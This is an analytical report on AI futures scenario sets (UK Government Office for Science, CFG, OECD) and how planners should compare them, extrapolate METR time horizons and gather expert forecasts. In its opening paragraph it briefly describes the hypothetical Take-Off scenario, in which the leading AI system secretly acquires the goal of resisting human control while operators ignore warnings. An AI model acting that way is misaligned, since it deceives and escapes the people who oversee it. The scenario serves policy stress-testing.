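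In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can finish tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, people still direct and check most of the work, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold most of the market, firms automate whole jobs, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029. The leading system has secretly acquired the goal of resisting human control, and because its operators are in an arms race, they dismiss the warning signs.

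| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario narratives. An annex to the same report gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution and access, so users who publish results should state which score they used.

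### Tracing a result to one parameter

Two parameters are confounded when they change together, so that nobody can tell which one caused a difference in results. To check a set for this, a user can count the parameters on which each pair of scenarios differs. Controlled variation requires pairs that differ on only one. Of the ten pairs in the UK set, six differ on five parameters and four differ on all six.

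Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but they differ on five other parameters. From Slow Burn to Open Frontier, distribution rises from 3 to 5, security falls from 4 to 2, adoption and labour displacement both rise from 1 to 3, and cooperation falls from 3 to 2. Suppose that Northland's cyber agency copes in Slow Burn and is overwhelmed in Open Frontier. Planners couldn't tell from this comparison which change was responsible. If free models have armed more criminals, Northland would want to replace old software faster. If hospitals are using more AI systems, which attackers can hijack, it would want to slow down their use of AI. If hostile states are attacking more often, it would want to work more closely with its allies' cyber agencies.

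Scenarios with the same score on an axis can also have different conditions. Slow Burn and Augmented Growth both score 3 for distribution and access. In Slow Burn, developers compete on price and AI is cheap almost everywhere, while in Augmented Growth a shortage of computing power restricts access to the most capable systems. They can share a score because the axis combines several questions, including how many companies lead, what AI costs and how good the free models are.

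The narratives make up for some of this. In the Open Frontier narrative, people can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so an official might reasonably blame those models for the cyber agency's trouble. But a colleague could point to the state cyberwarfare in the same scenario, and running the plan again would not settle the argument.

They could settle it with extra scenarios that each change a single score. Four would be especially useful:

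| Starting point | Single change | What a user could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Capability from 1 to 3 | Whether the plan copes with much abler AI that few organisations rely on |
| Slow Burn | Distribution from 3 to 5 | Whether free models are enough to break the plan |
| Augmented Growth | Adoption from 4 to 1 | Whether the plan depends on rapid uptake |
| Take-Off | Security from 1 to 4 | Whether the plan fails because AI is powerful or because it is out of control |

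A single change can still give the wrong impression. Suppose the cyber agency needs 10 emergency teams in Slow Burn and 40 in Open Frontier, and that only distribution and security affect this number:

| | Security 4 | Security 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution 3 | 10 teams | 16 teams |
| Distribution 5 | 14 teams | 40 teams |

Free models add 4 teams if security is good and 24 if it is poor, so the agency needs all four combinations of model availability and security. The UK set has only two of them. Covering every combination of the five scores on which Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ would take 32 scenarios, 30 more than the agency has.

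Suppose ten officials need a day to test one plan in one scenario, and each of the thirteen departments and agencies in the UK workshops tests one plan. Each scenario then requires 130 working days of staff time, so the four in the table would require 520 and the 30 would require 3,900. Somebody also has to write the scenarios, and officials who have read a dozen will start to confuse them.

An easier solution is to publish the variants as short amendments, such as "Slow Burn, except that free models match the best private ones". A department would use an amendment only if its plan passed one scenario and failed another, and its officials disagreed about why.

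Some variants would be hard to write because the parameters depend on one another, so changing only one can make a scenario fail a consistency check. The Government Office for Science says scenario axes should be independent, but it lists many links between its own. It expects more capable AI to concentrate development in fewer hands, weaken security, strain cooperation, spread more widely and displace more workers. A version of Take-Off with good security must therefore explain how safety research kept up with such rapid progress.

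### Capable AI that few people use

The Government Office for Science points out one of these links itself. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because people find more uses for reliable systems and trust them more. It acknowledges that adoption could lag behind capability if access is limited, or if laws, habits and organisational problems get in the way, and that job losses might then be lower too.

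All three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of 4 or 5. A department that uses only those three, as the health department did, therefore assumes widespread adoption in every case.

Yet slow adoption of capable AI would not be surprising. According to the office's own evidence, only about one in four British firms uses AI as of 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms do. This combination could be the most dangerous one for the hospitals, because criminals need no procurement process and could start using a capable system within days, while hospitals spent years deciding whether to use it for defence. None of the five scenarios describes this. The first variant in the table of extra scenarios would, if its description specified that the low adoption score applies to hospitals and not to criminals.

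### Leaving out UK policy

Neither UK set includes any new action by the British government, for the same reason that the climate baselines leave out climate policy. The Government Office for Science deliberately left any largely favourable scenario out of the first set, because most of the experts it consulted thought that a good outcome would require government action. It conceded that nobody could plausibly expect the government to do nothing until 2030. The five scenarios helped departments find the weaknesses of a policy but did little to help them prepare to take advantage of a good outcome.

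The 2026 set adds Augmented Growth for more balance, but this scenario comes close to breaking the rule. It scores 5 for cooperation because allies, including the Five Eyes countries, have agreed on international safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so it has apparently signed the agreement already. Officials who want to test whether Britain should sign such an agreement would first have to remove British participation from the scenario, and then decide whether the other countries would have gone ahead without it.

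Other governments act freely in the set. In Take-Off, for example, the United States controls who can use the leading systems, and China nationalises its AI industry. This suits British departments, which have to accept what other countries do, but an American agency would find its own government's decisions already made. A set meant for several countries could keep the laws already in force everywhere and leave out any participating government's new measures on the question the plan addresses. A set for testing rules on free models would then contain no new rules on free models from those governments, but it could still include a trade war.

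### A set built on speed and concentration

CFG presents its 2025 scenarios using just two variables. One is whether progress is gradual or AI speeds up its own development, leading to fast progress towards fully autonomous systems. The other is whether a single dominant actor leads development or several compete. The five core scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

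The Centre for Future Generations developed its two-variable scenarios from the nine parameters it had kept, which give 512 yes-or-no combinations. Its staff removed the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these after comments from a group of experts. Two variables are much easier to remember than nine, or than the UK's six, but readers are less likely to notice that the other parameters still vary from scenario to scenario.

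Plateau and Big AI, for example, differ in more than whether gradual progress is spread among many developers or concentrated in a few. AI agents in Plateau remain unreliable at long tasks, while those in Big AI can carry out complex work in finance and drug discovery. If a plan works in only one of these scenarios, the reason may be the concentration of power or the better agents.

The paired endings come closer to controlled variation, because both endings of a core scenario share the same history until they diverge. In Plateau, the leading company starts an enormous training run in 2027. In the first ending, the run brings only modest improvements, investment dries up, and society gets used to cheap and limited AI. In the second, the run succeeds, a rival releases a free model that is nearly as good, and hackers remove the safeguards. The endings differ in both how capable AI becomes and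 whether the safeguards hold, so a user still cannot separate their effects.

Arms Race does better because it has two endings, a war and a long standoff. The first draft assumed that an AI race between states would end in war, but some of the experts doubted this, so the Centre for Future Generations wrote both endings. A defence ministry can hold the race fixed and ask how much of its plan depends on whether fighting breaks out.

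### Choosing scenarios for maximum diversity

Experts who choose scenarios by discussion or voting may pick several that are similar. Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, notes that nearly all scenarios about sustainability fall into six familiar types, such as business as usual or regional competition. He calls a set narrow if its scenarios are all alike, unbalanced if it leaves part of the range of possible futures uncovered, and diverse if it covers the range evenly. By this standard, the first UK set was deliberately unbalanced, because it left out the favourable futures.

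Diversity can be a matter of calculation. A method called Scenario Diversity Analysis gives a distance for each pair of scenarios, and authors can then look for the set that is most spread out. Carlsen reports these distances for the five climate pathways:

| Distance | Pairs of pathways |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | SSP2 and SSP4 |
| 3.7 | SSP1 and SSP2; SSP3 and SSP4 |
| 3.9 | SSP1 and SSP4; SSP1 and SSP5; SSP2 and SSP3 |
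| 4.6 | SSP2 and SSP5 |
| 4.8 | SSP4 and SSP5 |
| 5.5 | SSP3 and SSP5 |
| 5.6 | SSP1 and SSP3 |

If a researcher has time for only three pathways, SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5 have the greatest total distance between them. Choosing these would mean dropping SSP2, the middle-of-the-road pathway that researchers use most often. SSP2 and SSP4 are the closest pair, so using both adds relatively little variety.

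Carlsen also asked ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the five narratives. In less than fifteen minutes it identified SSP2 and SSP4 as similar and SSP3 as unlike the rest, which roughly matches the calculation. This was one trial of a model that is now several generations old. He warns that nobody can trace how a chatbot reaches such a judgement or reliably repeat it, which is a serious drawback for a set that many organisations are supposed to trust.

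A simple version of the calculation for the UK set adds up the differences between two scenarios' scores on all six axes. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair, 8 points apart, and Slow Burn and Take-Off are the furthest apart, at 17. For a department with time for three scenarios, two sensible definitions of diversity lead to different choices. Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Take-Off have the greatest total distance, but a department that wants to avoid any two being close together would replace Slow Burn with Open Frontier.

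The sums also give adoption and security equal weight. A cyber agency might reasonably count security twice, which would bring Slow Burn and Transformation Economy closer together relative to the other pairs, because both score 4 on security. Choosing scenarios by calculation therefore still requires judgement, but it makes the judgements explicit so that others can check them.

Diversity and controlled variation are conflicting aims when choosing scenarios. Two scenarios that differ on only one five-point axis can be at most 4 points apart, which is half the distance between the closest pair in the UK set. Selecting only for distance will always exclude such pairs as near-duplicates, even though they are the pairs that can show why a plan fails. A set meant to serve both aims needs a few widely spaced scenarios that everybody uses, and close variants of them for users who need to find the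 cause of a failure.

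## Turning a capability scenario into numbers

To decide whether it needs trained staff in 2028 or in 2030, a cyber agency needs to know what AI can do at each date, in a unit it can relate to its own work. A capability score of 3 is not enough for that decision. In their OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe AI's ability both as scores for nine separate abilities and as the length of task it can complete. They also publish most of their method, so readers can repeat the calculation and judge how far to trust it.

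### Four speeds of progress

All four scenarios start from the AI systems of 2025 and end in mid-2030.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, developers reach fundamental limits soon after 2025. More people use AI in 2030, but the best systems can do little more than before and still need detailed instructions and checking. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to airliners, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and have flown at about 500 knots ever since.

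In Progress Slows, AI completes well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, and people review its important decisions. The scenario's historical comparison is with antibiotics, many of which scientists discovered between the 1940s and the 1960s before they ran out of ones that were easy to find.

In the Progress Continues scenario, AI improves as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. It can do many purely digital professional jobs that take a person a month. People set the general direction and the limits.

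In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, partly because AI systems help develop their successors. Robots still mostly lag behind people.

The scenarios specify only what AI can do. Each is compatible with high or low investment and with eager or reluctant users, so a ministry has to add its own assumptions about access and adoption, which the UK set would have supplied. By keeping those assumptions the same across scenarios, the ministry can avoid the confounding in the UK set. If its plan then works under Progress Slows but fails under Progress Continues, the cause must be the greater ability of AI.

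### Scores for nine abilities

The scores come from the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial scale on which 5 means roughly human level. The first column below shows the OECD's ratings of the best systems of late 2024, which are also the scores for the Progress Stalls scenario.

| Ability | Late 2024 and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
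| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking its own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation (handling objects) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence (acting independently in natural surroundings) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

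Separate scores help users decide which scenarios matter to them. A hospital that hopes to replace its porters with robots can treat Stalls and Slows as nearly the same future, but one that wants AI to write its letters can't, because the language score rises from 3 in Stalls to 4 in Slows.

The scale is coarse, however. In Progress Slows, five of the nine abilities improve by less than a full point, so the table shows no change in them. Hobbs and colleagues also stress that the scores are hypothetical.

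The main scenarios assume that the different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Eight variants drop this assumption:

| Variant | Based on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving from 2 to 3 |
| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition from 2 to 3 |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Both physical abilities from 2 to 3 |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction from 3 to 2 |
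| Forgetful AI | Continues | Memory and problem solving from 4 to 3, social interaction from 3 to 2 |
| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision from 4 to 3, both physical abilities from 3 to 2 |
| Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | Both physical abilities from 4 to 5 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Both physical abilities from 4 to 5, everything else above 5 |

Three of these (AI as a Narrow Tool, Simple AI Agents and Socially-Limited AI) each change only one score, so planners can test the effect of that score alone, which the UK set doesn't allow. For example, a health ministry might plan to have AI talk to patients and their families. If the plan works in Progress Slows but fails in Socially-Limited AI, the ministry knows that the plan depends on social ability.

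Some variants, such as Forgetful AI, have to change more than one score to be consistent. An assistant that cannot remember last week's conversation will also handle relationships badly and struggle with problems that depend on context.

### From a doubling time to a task length

The scores have no time scale between 2025 and 2030, so an agency that wants to work out what AI will do in 2028 needs the task lengths instead. For software work, Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 and a doubling time of seven months. The scenarios differ in how the doubling time changes after that. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before in Progress Slows, the same time in Progress Continues, and 10% less time in Progress Accelerates. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing.

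Let d be the length of the first doubling in months, and let each doubling take r times as long as the previous one. The time needed for n doublings is then

T = d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by r and subtracting the original equation removes almost all the terms and leaves

T = d(rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1)

If r is 1, this formula would divide by zero, but T is simply n × d. Planners usually know the date and want the number of doublings, so they need the formula the other way round:

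n = log(1 + T(r − 1)/d) / log r

August 2025 to June 2030 is 58 months. In Progress Slows, r is 1.3, so successive doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 months and so on. The bracket comes to 1 + 58 × 0.3/7 = 3.49, which gives n = 4.76. The horizon in mid-2030 is then 137 × 2^4.76, or about 3,710 minutes (62 hours).

| Scenario | r | Doublings by June 2030 | Calculated 50% horizon | Figure in the OECD paper |
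|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | – | 1 | 274 minutes | 4 hours |
| Slows | 1.3 | 4.8 | 62 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 1 | 8.3 | 713 hours (30 days of 24 hours) | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 0.9 | 16.7 | Beyond the cap | More than 1 month |

The published figures appear to be rounded down, which would explain some of the small differences. For mathematics in Progress Stalls, the paper gives 3 hours, but twice the starting value is 3 hours 58 minutes. The figure of 24 days results from eight doublings, which take 56 months, two fewer than the 58 used here.

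### How much depends on the growth rule

Hobbs and colleagues describe their 10% acceleration as "relatively arbitrary". Small changes to r have very large effects:

| r | Calculated horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 62 hours |
| 1.1 | 184 hours |
| 1 | 713 hours |
| 0.95 | 3,150 hours |
| 0.9 | 250,000 hours |

When r is below 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, d/(1 − r). With a first doubling of seven months and r = 0.9, that time is 70 months, so the formula predicts an infinite horizon in June 2031. Close to that date its results are almost meaningless, because moving the end of the scenario from June to October 2030 would make the horizon 14 times longer.

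Hobbs and colleagues test the growth rule by asking when AI would reach the level of Progress Accelerates under different values of r. They do not state what task length corresponds to that level, but any number of doublings between about 19.6 and 21.3, such as 20, fits all four of their dates.

| r | Arrival date in the OECD paper | Date of 20 doublings | Date when the horizon reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
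| 0.7 | 2027 | July 2027 | June 2027 |
| 0.9 | 2030 | September 2030 | January 2029 |
| 0.97 | 2034 | June 2034 | December 2029 |
| 1 | 2037 | April 2037 | June 2030 |

Twenty doublings turn 137 minutes into 273 years of continuous work. The paper caps its projections at 43,830 minutes, or about one month, on the assumption that task length is no longer a useful measure of ability beyond that. The horizon reaches this cap after 8.3 doublings, so the published dates depend on extending the measure more than eleven doublings past the cap.

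The growth rule matters less if planners stop at the cap. The dates in the last column span three years instead of ten. These dates don't replace the published ones, since AI that can complete month-long software projects may still fall well short of human ability in other areas. But they are the latest dates for which the calculation has a clear meaning.

A single growth rule also can't describe every plausible path. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. If the horizon doubles every seven months until December 2027 and then stops, it ends at 37 hours, below the 62 hours that Progress Slows reaches in mid-2030. But AI reaches 37 hours fifteen months earlier than in Progress Slows, which matters a great deal to a hospital with old software in 2028. Authors should therefore publish the whole path, because the end point alone makes the plateau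 look like the easier scenario.

### Whose month, and which minutes

The cap of 43,830 minutes is 730.5 hours, the full length of an average calendar month. The right unit for time horizons is the working month of about 167 hours that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses, because METR's task times exclude nights and weekends.

A calendar month (730.5 hours) is 4.4 times as long as a working month (167 hours). At a constant doubling time of seven months, the horizon reaches a working month in March 2029 and a calendar month in June 2030, so the choice of month shifts the date by fifteen months. The earlier date is close to the central estimate of METR's own extrapolation, mid-2029.

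The figures given in days have the same problem. The "2 days" of Progress Slows are 62 hours, which is nearly eight working days. The "24 days" of Progress Continues are about three and a half months of full-time work, although the scenario's description refers to tasks that take a person roughly a month. An official who reads the description and an analyst who uses the number will plan for different abilities.

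Planners also need to know whose working hours they are counting. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched what METR would have predicted from the contractors' times. If a hospital's software team estimates that a job would take its own experts 10 hours, the job might count as 50 to 180 hours on METR's scale. At a seven-month doubling time, this difference equals 16 to 29 months of progress, more than the difference between the two kinds of month.

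The starting value has a problem of its own. The paper's table of starting values has 137 minutes for software, but its text gives GPT-5 a horizon of 217 minutes. METR puts GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. Somebody probably read "2 h 17" as 217. Two checks support this explanation:

- Doubling 137 minutes gives the 4 hours of Progress Stalls, after rounding down, while doubling 217 would give 7 hours.
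- The text also gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. METR's original paper found 80% horizons to be 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. The ratio is 5.3 with 137 minutes and 8.3 with 217.

The error is therefore harmless to the scenarios themselves, but anyone who copies 217 from the text will start almost five months ahead.

When METR introduced its newer set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. With the older starting value and doubling time, the horizon reaches the cap in May 2029. With the newer ones, it does so in May 2028. A planner who takes the starting value from one version and the doubling time from the other will get a date that doesn't match either version's projection.

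Even within one version, the starting value is uncertain. The confidence interval for the older estimate runs from 68 to 281 minutes, a range equivalent to 14 months of progress. One reason, according to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, is that only 14 of the tasks in METR's original paper had estimated lengths of between one and four hours, the range that includes GPT-5's horizon. The post argues against drawing large inferences about AI timelines from so few tasks. That is a good reason not to treat any single path as a forecast. The uncertainty matters less in a stress test, where users only need to start from the same number, but scenario authors should still publish the interval so that users can test other starting values.

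### Other kinds of work

Software is only one of seven kinds of task in the OECD paper. The starting values and doubling times come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which converts results from existing tests into time horizons.

| Task | Start (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month | >1 month |
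| Mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month | >1 month |
| Software | 137 | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | >1 month |
| Driving without human intervention | 93 | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Using a computer | 1.8 | 4 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | >1 month | >1 month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | >1 month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 | 6 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | >1 month |

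(The "1 month" for science questions in Progress Continues has presumably lost its ">" sign, because the slower scenario already exceeds a month.)

The scenarios barely differ for driving. Because r applies to each doubling, not each year, it has little effect on an ability that doubles only about three times before 2030. A transport ministry that tests a plan for driverless buses in both Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates is mostly running the same test twice. It would learn more from changing the doubling time.

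On the science test, an AI system that starts at 741 minutes and improves at a constant pace reaches the one-month cap in about 15 months, but it is hard to imagine an exam question that takes a month. METR warns that many of its estimates lie outside the range of task lengths in the original tests. The best models do hardly any worse on science questions that take people longer, so METR can't measure their horizons reliably. A scenario set would do better to use percentage scores for this kind of task.

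AI systems are weak at using computers, but that could change quickly. In one test, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its developers examined. If clicking becomes accurate, the horizon could jump in a way that can't be predicted from a doubling time.

METR considers each of these results noisy. It also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely mostly on skills that none of the tests cover. A health ministry therefore can't use any row of the table to plan its nursing workforce.

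### Other yardsticks

The OECD paper's scenario descriptions use horizons at a 50% success rate, but its chart of the software paths uses 80%. An 80% horizon that starts at 26 minutes and doubles every seven months reaches 135 hours in mid-2030, compared with 713 hours at 50%. It reaches a working month in August 2030, 17 months later than at 50%. Planners can't safely convert a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon by dividing by five. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest a factor of between five and ten for tasks other than software. A scenario set that needs both success rates should give each its own starting value.

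Epoch AI's capability index combines the results of many tests into one score, so it can remain useful after the best models have mastered any single test. That makes it a good check on whether AI as a whole is keeping pace with a scenario. But its points don't correspond to any amount of work, so a cyber agency can't assess the effects of a ten-point rise the way it could assess the effects of AI that can complete a week-long hacking project.

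Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It has a physical unit, and its growth is visible in power stations and data centres. Developers have more than quadrupled the compute used for the largest models every year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that developers could continue at this pace until 2030, when the largest training run would use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4. That run might need 6 gigawatts of power, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all American data centres at the time of the estimate.

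Compute is useful for checking whether a scenario is physically possible. A scenario with rapid growth needs enough electricity, or an explanation of how developers managed without it. But compute is a poor measure of ability. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a 2025 model in 2030 with less than 1% of the compute. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how much compute it used for GPT-5, so outsiders can't tell whether that model's results came from more compute or better methods.

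A fourth option is the share of AI research that AI does itself. Of these measures, it bears most directly on whether progress will accelerate, but people can define it in several ways. AI wrote an estimated 29% of the Python code produced by American programmers in December 2024, for example, but this does not mean they worked 29% faster. In one set of trials, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks at a 26% higher rate. In another trial, experienced programmers were about 20% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

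Even when AI does most of the work in a research project, the remaining human work limits how much faster the project can go. If AI takes over 80% of the hours and finishes its part instantly, people still have to do the other 20%. The project goes at most five times as fast, and less if it has to wait for computing power. A scenario that uses AI's share of the work as a measure should specify whether this is the share of code, hours or completed projects, and should give the overall speed of research separately.

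For most plans, task length is still the best main measure because users can compare it with jobs they know. The other measures are more useful for checking the scenario than for replacing task length.

### A minimal specification

A capability path needs seven entries before two organisations can be sure of calculating the same thing. For a version of Progress Continues in working hours, they could be:

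| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Time horizon on software tasks, best public model |
| Version | METR's original set of tasks |
| Success rate | 50% |
| Unit | Hours of work by a skilled newcomer to the project, 167 to the month |
| Start value | 137 minutes in August 2025 (interval 68 to 281) |
| Growth rule | First doubling takes 7 months, r = 1 |
| Cap | 167 hours |

Anyone can now calculate that the horizon is about 40 hours in January 2028 and reaches the cap in March 2029. After that, the scenario should use words, or scores like the OECD's, instead of task lengths to describe what AI can do.

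The scenarios in a set should differ only in their growth rule, so that users can trace differences in results to the speed of progress.

The chosen version of the task set needs tasks long enough to measure the whole path. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable even with the tasks it introduced in January 2026, and the example uses the original set, which has fewer long tasks. The example passes 16 hours in the spring of 2027. From then on, nobody could use either set to check whether AI was following the scenario, so a version with longer tasks would be needed.

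The specification also makes disagreements easier to locate. The invented developer in the first section expected AI to finish month-long software projects by January 2028. With the start value in the table, the horizon does not reach 167 hours until May 2028, even at r = 0.9. The developer must therefore expect faster growth than in Progress Accelerates or think the 2025 start value is too low, and the ministry can ask which. The start value might seem too low because METR has since measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

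## Gathering expert judgement and deciding whether to attach probabilities

METR can measure a starting value for a capability path, but scenario authors have to ask experts how fast AI will improve in 2028 or how readily hospitals will adopt it. How they ask affects which scenarios they write, and it matters even more if they want to attach probabilities to them.

### Ways to ask experts

| Method | Works well for | Common failure |
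|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Finding candidate parameters and hearing views that people would not voice in a meeting | The interviewer's questions steer the answers |
| Workshops | Checking whether the parts of a scenario fit together | People follow the first or most senior speaker |
| Delphi rounds | Numbers, such as a doubling time | Estimates drift towards the middle |
| Voting | Choosing among drafts, as in the first UK set | Unpopular but important scenarios drop out |
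| Forecasting panels | Probabilities and dates | Answers depend heavily on the wording |

In the Delphi method, participants give their estimates anonymously, see a summary of everybody's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. Anonymity stops junior people from deferring to senior ones, but it doesn't prevent herding. Suppose nine experts expect a doubling time of seven months and a tenth expects four, because she has seen how well a new training method works. If she moves to six after reading the other answers, the group looks more united, but the scenario authors have lost the most useful information they were given. They can limit this loss by publishing the first-round estimates as well as the last.

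They should also collect reasons, because people with different beliefs can give similar numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people whose forecasts point the same way disagree deeply in their written reasons. Some, for example, attribute the rapid building of data centres to a bubble.

Delphi rounds are slow, and participants drop out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a version in which generative AI helps the group move towards consensus, which might reduce both problems. Workshops are quicker but usually small. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign group, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked mixed teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters to estimate probabilities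 for related questions. About twenty people took part, but each question received only five or six forecasts on average, and Metaculus and FLI warn against treating the results as authoritative.

A larger sample can still be a skewed one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and checks their accuracy, met this problem in a survey on AI and the American economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, or 3%, completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who did so were younger and more often European than those invited. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of economist they were short of, one forecast for 2050 fell from 58% to 55%. (It was the share of American adults who would be working or looking for work if AI progressed rapidly.)

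Such weights can correct for age and continent, but not for the interest in AI that makes someone willing to spend eight hours on a survey about it. Beliefs about AI also affect answers to narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster improvement on benchmarks. The choice of whom to invite to a workshop can therefore determine much of its result.

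Judgements from developers' staff are the hardest to weigh. These experts have seen unreleased models, but many also have a financial stake in the answer. That stake could bias their forecasts in either direction, since a forecast of rapid progress attracts investors and a forecast of slow progress may discourage regulators. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The company heads may know more, or their commercial interests may inflate their predictions. Scenario authors can't settle the question, but they can report developers' staff as a separate group so that readers can see how much this group changes the overall results.

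### The same three scenarios, put to several groups

Karger and colleagues asked every group about the same three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Fast improvements to things like solar cells, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
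| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how many people use it. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the groups gave these average probabilities:

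| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 38% | 62% together with rapid | |
| Superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

(The combined figure for the AI experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study.)

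The group averages are close together, but forecasts vary widely within each group. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Many of the economists would therefore disagree with a planner who quoted "14%" as their view.

It is also not quite a probability of rapid progress. The survey asked people to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and to say how likely each scenario was to be the panel's most common choice. The researchers need a question of this kind if they are to score the answers later, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. But the answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gives the example of somebody who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. This person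 expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress really is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The correct answer to the survey question is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

or 36%, well above what the person believes about AI.

A worse mistake prompted the post. The first LEAP report said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the question had asked experts to predict what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The institute corrected the wording, but titotal suspects that many respondents had also misread the question. If so, nobody knows what the 23% measures. He proposes asking people directly what they believe and adding a separate question that can be scored.

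The 2026 survey may also have an anchoring problem. Its question page showed respondents the averages from an earlier panel, which were 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' figure for moderate progress, 47.4%, almost matches the earlier panel's. That may be a coincidence, since their other two figures differed from those on the page.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the LEAP mistake, objects that even the slowest scenario assumes a good deal of progress, so anyone who expects AI to stall has to choose it as the nearest match. The set has no counterpart to the OECD's Progress Stalls. The objection is now much weaker for software. Completing half of all eight-hour jobs amounts to a 50% time horizon of eight hours, which the best models have already passed on METR's tasks, though they do worse on real work. The objection is stronger for the dishwasher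 robots, and it shows why a set of scenarios needs one at each end of the range if people are asked to assign probabilities to them.

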